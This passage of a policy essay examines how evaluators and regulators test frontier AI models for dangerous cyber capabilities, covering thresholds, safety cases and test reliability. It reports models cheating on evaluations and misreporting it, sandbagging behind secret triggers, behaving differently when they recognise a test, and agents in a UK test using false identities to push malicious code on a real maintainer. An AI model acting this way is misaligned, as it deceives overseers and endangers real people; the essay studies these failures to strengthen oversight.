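| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. That is enough to show that larger budgets help across a whole suite, but five failures on one task rule out very little. At $10 an attempt, 6,000 attempts would cost $60,000 for one task and about $4.3 million for a suite of 71. Testers can reduce the cost by pooling results from similar tasks, but they then have to assume the tasks are similar.

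The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker works under the same conditions as the tester. More attempts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they cannot correct a poor set-up. If all 50 attempts failed because the model lacked one tool, another 5,000 would fail too, and an attacker who supplied the tool might succeed straight away.

Success is much stronger evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The same arithmetic gives a 95% lower bound of about 78% on its success rate, from a quarter as many attempts as the clean result above. Better tools or a larger budget could only raise the figure. A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task, whereas a failure may mean that it ran out of tokens, lacked a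 tool, was unlucky or recognised the test and held back. (Success has to be genuine, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.)

However, a model can complete a test task without reaching a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties, notes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of capability but cannot establish that a model has reached it. Such tests are easier than the real-world tasks they represent. If a model cannot break into a weakly defended practice network, even after testers have made a serious effort to elicit its abilities, it probably cannot break into a bank's network. But a model that succeeds on the practice network may still fail against the bank. Testers therefore need easy tasks to argue that a model is below the threshold, and hard, realistic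 ones to show that it is above.

### From a score to High and Critical

OpenAI's framework sets two levels for cyber capability. The definition of the Critical level refers to zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Apply strong security controls; add safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
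| Critical | With tools but no human help, it develops working zero-day attacks of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or it plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough |

Neither definition mentions a time horizon or a success rate. To connect them to test scores, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A model that scores above one may have reached the level, and OpenAI can then call in experts and outside evaluators. The final decision rests on what the company calls holistic judgment. This is sensible in a way, since nobody has shown how many hours on AISI's scale correspond to a real attack on a hospital. But two competent testers could therefore get the same scores and reach different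 verdicts.

Whether a test result meets a threshold depends heavily on how words such as "hardened" and "many" are interpreted. OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), based partly on expert assessments against a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, but only because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also objects that a model could greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automated their work. The objection seems right about the examples in the definition, but the more general phrase about removing bottlenecks could cover such a model.

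A company can make up for some of this vagueness by deciding how to treat a model when tests can't settle whether it has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It has also treated earlier models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is the right default because failing to find a capability in testing proves little. To be a firm rule, it still needs to specify what success rate testing must rule out, because no amount of testing can rule out a rate of one in a billion.

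The threshold also has to be low enough to leave time to act. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with another model in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach the High level. On AISI's February trend, a model's time horizon grows by more than half in three months. A lab that tests every three months and wants its safeguards ready before the horizon reaches eight hours would have to start preparing them when it reaches about five hours, or earlier if progress is faster than the trend again.

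Safeguards take time to design as well. OpenAI published the framework in April 2025 without specifying what would count as adequate protection at the Critical level, and it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra may have reached the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

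### Thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers have mostly based the trigger on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which requires no test of the model itself. In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26. The justification is that models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable.

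A developer can easily calculate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas testers need a model to test. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 90 days perform about 3.1 × 10^25 in total, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that companies report, with no independent technical way to check them.

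| | Training compute | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Very low for the developer; outsiders need its records or a way to monitor its chips | About $10 per attempt in AISI's March study, plus the much harder work of building realistic tasks |
| Ways round it | Copy a larger model's abilities, or use more computing power after training | Test with small budgets, poor tools or unsuitable tasks |
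| Ageing | More models cross a fixed number, while better methods make smaller models dangerous | Models complete the hardest tasks, and better tools make old results too low |

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much various methods could reduce the compute a developer needs for training. Using an existing model to help train a new one can cut it by a factor of up to about ten. Enlarging an existing model instead of starting again cuts it by 20–76%. The largest reductions come from increasing the compute a model uses each time someone runs it, where 100 to 1,000 times more usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. A developer could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations by training one with 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold.

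This would be an expensive way to serve millions of customers, but an attacker may need only a few good answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many methods stop helping beyond a certain point, so a model as old as GPT-4 might gain little from 100,000 times more computation. But the problem is likely to grow, given AISI's finding that newer models gain more from larger budgets. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes obligations based on computation used after training.

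A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the European threshold of 10^25, but no known model had reached 10^26. The European Commission can amend its threshold as technology changes, but no single number solves the problem. A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models that have become cheap to train, but it would also exempt smaller models that better methods have made dangerous.

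Gavin Newsom, California's governor, raised a more basic objection when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. He asked whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. California's later law still used a compute threshold. The best defence of that choice is that compute thresholds and risk thresholds serve different purposes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer evaluation. The developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold then has to do some testing, but regulators don't have to examine every small model on the market.

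A filter does more damage when it misses a dangerous model, because the model may then never be tested. EU law partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities are high enough. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training helps them benefit from extra computation in use. That would catch the example above only if the threshold included models at exactly 10^24.

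### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In an invented example, 200 people a year try to carry out a devastating attack, and a new model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises from one every 500 years to one every 50. Researchers can try to estimate the chances, but no experiment can determine whether one successful attack every 50 years is acceptable in exchange for the model's benefits.

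At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Company leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has promised not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues likewise found that every company they assessed scored poorly on stating how much risk it would accept.

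California's law has had little influence on OpenAI's capability levels. To meet the state's definition of catastrophic risk, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The older *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the top cyber tier in the newer framework is almost identical to the older one's Critical level, and the tier below it includes both of the examples that define High. The capability levels barely changed when the financial threshold fell by a factor of at least a hundred, so OpenAI probably did not derive them from a calculation of expected harm.

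OpenAI can also relax the duties attached to a level. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. This is a reasonable policy for a single company, since its safeguards achieve less once attackers can use the other developer's model. But the policy also lets the least careful developer influence how much risk everyone else accepts.

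A legislature could set the level instead, but the law would have to be much more specific than existing ones. It might require 95% confidence that a model succeeds in less than 1% of realistic eight-hour attacks, with 50 million tokens per attempt and its safeguards off. A developer could meet that standard if its model failed every one of about 300 attempts. Legislators would still have to justify the 1% figure, and testers would have to keep the tasks realistic as defences and models improved.

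## How far can a regulator trust the test results?

A rule that required 300 failed attempts would only make it less likely that a clean result was due to chance. A regulator who relies on that result is still assuming that the testers set the right tasks, that the model did not hold back, and that it will behave the same way once customers are using it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to write such assumptions down and justify them, and that outside experts should review the justifications. Development should stop if a test reveals an unacceptable danger, and also if the justifications are inadequate. For a model that already exists, they name three assumptions:

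- *Complete threat models.* The evaluators have considered every way the model could cause the harm.
- *Valid proxy tasks.* A model that fails the practice task could not do the real one.
- *Adequate elicitation.* The testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse, because testers can study what malicious people know and give themselves better access to the model than those people will have. They see no current way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no human has thought of. Their argument was mostly theoretical in 2024, but evaluators have since gathered evidence on each assumption.

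### Routes that testers did not plan for

In July 2026 AISI gave seven models a cyber challenge on simulated networks, and agents running on two of them took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says the institute had never seen a model try to manipulate real people like this. AISI had not told the agents to avoid such behaviour because it had seen no clear need. It had been testing frontier models for almost three years by then, so its threat model was probably about as good as anyone's, but it was still incomplete.

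The incident also shows how a proxy task can mislead. A practice network tests whether a model can find and exploit technical flaws. If a model can also get into a system by deceiving the person who maintains it, failing the technical test does not prove that the system is safe from it. (The deception failed in this case, so the incident reveals a route that the test left out, without showing that the route works.)

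Evaluators can add a threat to their tests once somebody has seen it. By late September AISI had a new evaluation for unsanctioned attacks, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried them out in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A regulator can require developers to update their threat models after every incident, but nobody can certify that a list of threats is complete.

Elicitation is difficult even when the model cooperates. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment relied partly on the trend from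 earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic, so a regulator who accepted it would be relying on a forecast and on the developer, as well as on the test results.

### Forecasting the next model

Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find it. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this. Three of them repeat the assumptions about threats, tasks and elicitation, but for models that nobody has built yet. The other four are that:

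- the dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor;
- the gap between them, in computing power, is large enough for testers to notice the precursor in time;
- evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable;
- their forecasts are accurate.

The record since then is mixed. METR found Mythos 5 roughly on trend, but the next two leading models exceeded AISI's February trend for cyber tasks. OpenAI's High level gave it some warning before Critical, but the time between the two was too short for the work OpenAI had put off until then. Thresholds based only on training compute also leave out an input that forecasters need to track.

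Barnett and Thiergart said in 2024 that forecasters had no track record. Forecasters now have a short one, which suggests that a regulator should ask for wide margins.

### Scores that are too high

Errors in a test mislead a regulator in different ways, depending on their direction.

| Error | A common cause | What the regulator gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ability looks greater than it is | The model cheats | Imposes duties on a model that does not need them |
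| Ability looks smaller than it is | Weak elicitation, or sandbagging | Lets a dangerous model through without safeguards |
| Good behaviour does not carry over to real use | The model recognises the test | Approves a model that will behave worse after release |

AI models now cheat on evaluations often enough to affect published results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. The models it tested had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. The task required hacking, but only within limits, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

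CyberScoop lists the five models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. AISI ran each one 475 times, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Another AI model then read the full record of each run and flagged cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and measured how much cheating it missed by checking it against examples people had found by hand.

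All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Mythos Preview. That is about 67 and 37 of the 475 runs. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

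When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

AISI has people review the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating remains in them. Such review takes time and does not always make a result usable. For example, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

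Even when reviewers catch every case of cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model completes 58 of 100 tasks, six of them by cheating, and the legal threshold is 55%. The model scores 58% if the six count as successes, 52% if they count as failures, and about 55.3% if they are excluded (52 of 94). It crosses the threshold under two of the three methods. Counting the six as failures may understate the model's ability, since a model that finds a shortcut may not attempt an honest solution it could have reached. The best approach is to remove the shortcut and run those tasks again.

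Some cheating is also evidence of the ability the test was supposed to measure. In one misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own evaluation systems that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. A regulator would learn more from the transcript of that task than from a score of zero.

An inflated ability score usually leads to too much caution, which is the less harmful mistake. Inflation is more dangerous when approval depends on a high score. If a lab uses one model to look for flaws in another's safeguards, and the first model fakes a thorough search, the lab will treat the result as evidence of safety even though the safeguards were not properly tested.

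### Scores that are too low

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, produces the more dangerous error. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) split into two teams to test whether evaluators could detect it. The researchers came from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored at least 10 percentage points lower on one or more tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The trigger let the researchers prove the ability was still there. The other three were honest, although the red team could give them harmless quirks that might look suspicious. The tests covered reasoning, science, coding, hacking and noughts and crosses.

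The blue team, three or four people who did not know which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could train them. To win, they had to assign each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, and each honest model no more than 50%.

The blue team lost badly, getting only one of the five models right, when tossing a coin for each would get two or three right on average. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they were confident about deploying was a sandbagger. Once they could train the models, they identified that sandbagger, but their total rose only to two out of five.

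Taylor and colleagues looked at ten methods in all, some of them only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

| What the evaluator can do | Methods | How well they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model and read its output | Transcript analysis, varied prompts, having the model write the user's side of the conversation | Unreliable, with many false alarms |
| Examine or disturb its internal activity | Probes for deception, probes for sandbagging, added noise, sparse autoencoders (which break the activity down into simpler features) | Some real signal, but hard to interpret and prone to false alarms |
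| Train it further | On the test task, on other tasks, on not refusing | One correct example of the test task brought out the hidden ability in both sandbaggers; other tasks helped only against broad sandbagging, and training against refusal did not help |

Training on one example was the best method by a clear margin, but it also raised the scores of some honest models, in one case by 10 points on the science test. A higher score after training therefore does not prove that the model was hiding anything.

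A regulator deciding which safeguards to require may not need proof of sandbagging. Testers could give every model the same brief training and use the higher of its scores from before and after. Someone who stole the model could train it too, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the first score was low because of sandbagging or clumsy prompting. Proof of concealment matters if the regulator wants to punish a developer.

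This solution has two practical problems. Testers need permission to train the model, which METR, for example, would not get from the ordinary query access it used for Mythos 5. They also need a correct example. A stronger model supplied it in the game, but if the model under test is the best in the world, a human expert would have to write it, and for some of the most worrying tasks no human has a solution either.

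The red team trained its models directly to sandbag, so the game resembles a dishonest developer trying to fool a regulator more than a model choosing on its own to hide an ability. Such a model might be easier to catch if it reasoned about its plan in writing, or harder if it resisted training meant to bring out the ability. Taylor and colleagues thought that basic monitoring would probably catch the models of 2025. They had one blue team and ten models across a trial game and the final game, so they could not estimate how often any method fails.

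### Good behaviour that may not last

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Even if no engineer intended it, this ability could make a model behave differently in tests than in real use, like a diesel car that recognised an emissions test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that frontier models do much better than chance when asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use. But a model might not notice a test unless asked, and even if it notices, it might not behave differently.

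*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. The measures fell into three loosely connected groups: how well a model detects a test, as shown by its behaviour; how its internal activity represents a test; and how much it reacts to wording about safety. A regulator therefore learns very little from a developer's report of "low evaluation awareness" unless the developer says which of these it measured.

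Studies disagree about whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements of awareness into the written reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on the models' answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention being tested tend to behave more safely. In one model, Kimi K2.5, they found that this awareness caused more refusals on a set of requests related to national security. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, which would make these results compatible.

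A model's score may also depend on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models are more likely to comply with a request when they think someone is measuring their capabilities. If so, awareness could raise one model's score on a hacking test and another model's score for refusing to hack. The paper recommends reporting each kind of awareness separately, because suppressing all of them together is not a reliable goal.

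Most published figures are counts of how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this method well by comparing safety tests with real traffic. Beam mentioned testing about as often in both, except in tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards). The report warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Another experiment described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* supports this warning. After researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations work, the models got better safety scores without ever mentioning a test.

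How often a model mentions being tested also depends on the stage of training. In the open model OLMo-3, such mentions were negligible after the initial training, rose when the model learned from example answers, fell when it learned from people's preferences, and rose again during reinforcement learning. The fall may mean that the model noticed fewer tests or only that it learned not to talk about them, and counting mentions cannot distinguish the two.

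A model that recognises when it is being tested could make the results misleading. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 10% when it does not, and it recognises three-quarters of tests. The measured rate would be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%, but the rate in ordinary use would be close to 10%, so the regulator would expect fewer than half the failures that actually occur.

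A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created AISI's July test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

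Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such an attack as important evidence, even if a developer argues that the model thought nobody was real. This advice seems right, because the people in the July incident were real.

Newer models have done better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training might have improved the models, or the models might be recognising the test. Either could produce the same good score, but only better training would give a regulator reason to expect good behaviour after release.

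### What evaluators can do about these errors

Reading transcripts is a good way to catch cheating, because cheating leaves a record. Evaluators increasingly use AI to do the reading, and CAISI built a tool to search its old transcripts for cases it had missed. But an automated search can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which the company's models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then screened 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Transcripts are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, because a model that hides its ability well looks like one that lacks it.

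Evaluators can also make tests harder for models to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting test questions to resemble real use, varying their format and including control versions. AISI collected records of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so that it could compare tests with real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses these records to separate clues to testing in the task itself from those in its surroundings. Better engineering can remove many clues in the surroundings, but an agent in another AISI experiment identified the institute by name despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

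Clues in the task that reveal a test may be impossible to remove. If a task gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, in a kind of job that nobody yet gives to models, the task itself is good evidence of a test. Realistic tests will therefore probably work best for everyday behaviour and worst for the catastrophic risks that governance is supposed to address.

One way round this requires access to the model's internals. Researchers can find a pattern of internal activity linked to awareness of being tested, then strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that doing this in a model with 32 billion parameters could double or triple its mentions of testing, or almost eliminate them, while random changes of the same size did neither. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers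 trained to write code in one style during tests and another in deployment. When they shifted its internal activity towards "deployment", the test style became less common. An evaluator could use the same technique to see how a model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. But the effects vary in size, and even in direction, between models, so evaluators would have to validate the technique on each model before a regulator could rely on it.

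Testing again after release is the most direct way to check whether earlier results hold in real use, because evaluators can observe that use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before using it widely inside the company, but the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that oversight should depend more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This works for problems that occur often and do limited damage each time, but a first month without incidents is little evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen.

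Incident reports can cover cases no evaluator planned, as AISI's did for attacks on outsiders, but they depend on somebody noticing the incident. The fourth incident that Anthropic found happened in January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August.

Other experts also need enough detail to check a result. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, point out that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They cite an index of transparency on which companies averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025, and on which no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. They want authors to list every safety claim in a paper, with its scope, its uncertainties and the evidence needed to check it, and to assign each claim to one of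 three levels:

- *Public.* Anyone can get the prompts, code and scoring rules and run the test again.
- *Controlled.* Publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material.
- *Restricted.* Not even confidential reviewers can see the evidence. The authors may mention the claim as context, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

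The proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which can reject a paper but cannot stop a company from making the same claim on its own website. A regulator could apply the rule to the documents that companies submit before a release. Full publication would carry a risk, though, because models that learn how evaluations work have been found to score better on safety, so confidential review is probably the better default for tests of catastrophic risk.

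A list of claims with their uncertainties is also a practical version of what Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare. Their rule also requires developers to halt development when the justifications fall short, which is much more demanding. They acknowledge that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule literally would have to stop frontier development now, as some people would like. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still act on any dangerous ability the tests found, and refuse to accept a clean result as proof of safety until the developer had justified its assumptions.

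### When the test itself causes harm

Good elicitation means giving a model what an attacker would have, which makes a test more dangerous to run. For its July test, AISI followed common practice by giving the agents access to the open internet and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

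Nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this. One agent left instructions and materials on a public site that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to think that no legitimate solution existed. This only partly explains the behaviour, because in some runs an agent with correct instructions still went outside the task.

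The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on July 28. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes, which it had made by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds the principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

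In the four incidents that Anthropic found, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* identifies the partner as Irregular and reports that OpenAI disclosed the same error with its own models. Live monitoring might have prevented these incidents, but AISI's new rule on internet access would not have, because nobody had decided to grant access.

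Tighter controls could make test results less accurate. An agent tested with restricted internet access may do worse than one a criminal runs without restrictions, so its score may be too low. AISI hopes to limit this effect by using fine-grained controls instead of cutting off access.

Pausing tests has a drawback too, because developers can release models in the meantime. In September, while AISI's most dangerous cyber tests were still on hold, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Any law that makes a release depend on outside testing will have to specify whether the release must wait when the tester has to stop.

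## How does a safety case turn research into a decision to train, deploy or stop?

A regulator that will not accept a clean test result as proof of safety could require a safety case as a basis for its decision. In a safety case, the developer explains why the tests were hard enough and why passing them shows that the model is safe to use. Someone else can then look for flaws in the explanation.

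Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from AISI and GovAI, provides a template for one kind of AI safety case. It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence.

- *Scope.* This states which system the case covers, how people will use it and which risks it deals with. A case for a model that runs on the developer's servers does not cover the same model with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot recall copies.
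- *Top claim.* This is the conclusion, for example that the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack.
- *Sub-claims.* These are narrower statements that together support the top claim. The lowest ones are specific enough to check, such as a score on a named test.
- *Arguments.* These connect the claims. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim about something hard to test with a claim about something similar that is easier to test.
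- *Evidence.* This can include test results, experiments on people, expert opinion and records of how the developer worked.
- *Defeaters.* These are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. The developer writes them down and says what it has done about each.

Every argument depends on a further claim that is easy to overlook. Decomposition works only if the parts cover everything, and substitution works only if the substitute is fair. For example, a developer who draws conclusions about a real network from a practice one has to defend the claim that the two are similar.

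### Who has to prove what

Suppose testers have three weeks to check a model for dangerous abilities, finish half the tasks and find nothing. If the rule restricts a model only when it crosses a threshold, the developer can go ahead. A developer that has to make a safety case must first explain why half the tasks were enough, and cannot go ahead until it does.

The difference is smaller when the main evidence for safety is that the developer repeatedly looked for danger and found none. The developer still has to argue that the search would have found the danger if it existed.

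Goemans and colleagues cite four types of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguished in 2024:

- *Inability:* the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.
- *Control:* the model could not cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place.
- *Trustworthiness:* the model could cause the harm, but will consistently behave well.
- *Deference:* AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the system to be safe.

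The simplest argument in a safety case is inability, meaning that the model cannot do the dangerous thing in question. Developers relied on this argument more than any other in 2024, but they can no longer use it once a model has the dangerous capability.

### A small case for a weak model

Suppose a company wants to sell access to Heron, an invented mid-sized model, through its own servers. It uses the AISI template to argue that Heron poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The company also needs separate cases for biological weapons and loss of control, and an argument that the combined risks are acceptable. The template's top claim has no numerical limit, because Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably measure these risks against one. The template also assumes that somebody else has already decided how much risk is acceptable.

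The company first divides cyberattacks into familiar and novel kinds. For the familiar kinds, it picks the easiest ways that Heron could do serious harm, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In one, Heron gives a technically minded amateur as much help finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The company argues that if Heron cannot provide that much help, it probably cannot help with harder attacks.

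To test this, the company uses two sets of practice tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Before testing Heron, it measures how well people do with only internet search. On the 100 flaw-finding tasks, amateurs solve 12 on average and apprentices solve 40. The company sets the limit at 30 to leave a margin. Heron solves 22 when it works as an agent, and amateurs who use it solve 19. The results on the exploitation tasks are also below the limit for that set.

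The company's conclusion depends on seven sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Where research comes in | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring of Heron's use and of new threats, with plans to revise the case or shut Heron down | Harm could spread before the company reacts, and the company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product |
| The company picked the right attackers, methods and targets | Threat research and review by outside experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
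| The practice tasks resemble real attacks | Experiments and expert judgment | The company could choose tasks that Heron does badly |
| A score below 30 means little practical help | Tests of amateurs and apprentices | Volunteers may be less determined than criminals |
| Heron scored below 30 | The capability evaluation, with an independent review | Testers could make mistakes in running or reading it |
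| The testers drew out Heron's full ability | Work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning | Attackers may have better methods or private training data |
| Heron did not sandbag | Fine-tuning, and trends across related models | Poor training examples may fail to bring out a hidden ability |

The claim about novel attacks is the weakest. The other six concern what Heron can do and how well the company measured it, whereas the evidence for this one is mostly a set of plans. The plans might show that the company would notice a new kind of attack and respond, but they provide little evidence of how likely such an attack is or how much damage it would do before the company responded.

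Feakins and colleagues criticise the same part of the template because it attaches evidence directly to the claim, with no argument in between. Writing out the missing argument would expose the problem, because the company would have to argue that it can always respond faster than serious harm spreads. It could also argue that a model that cannot match an apprentice is unlikely to invent a new kind of attack. That seems plausible for attacks that need technical skill, but less so for attacks that rely on deceiving people, as the agents in AISI's July incident tried to do.

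The inference from easy attacks to hard ones is also weaker than it looks. An expert who can spot a model's mistakes may get more out of it than an amateur can, so Heron could give amateurs little help and still save professional attackers a lot of time.

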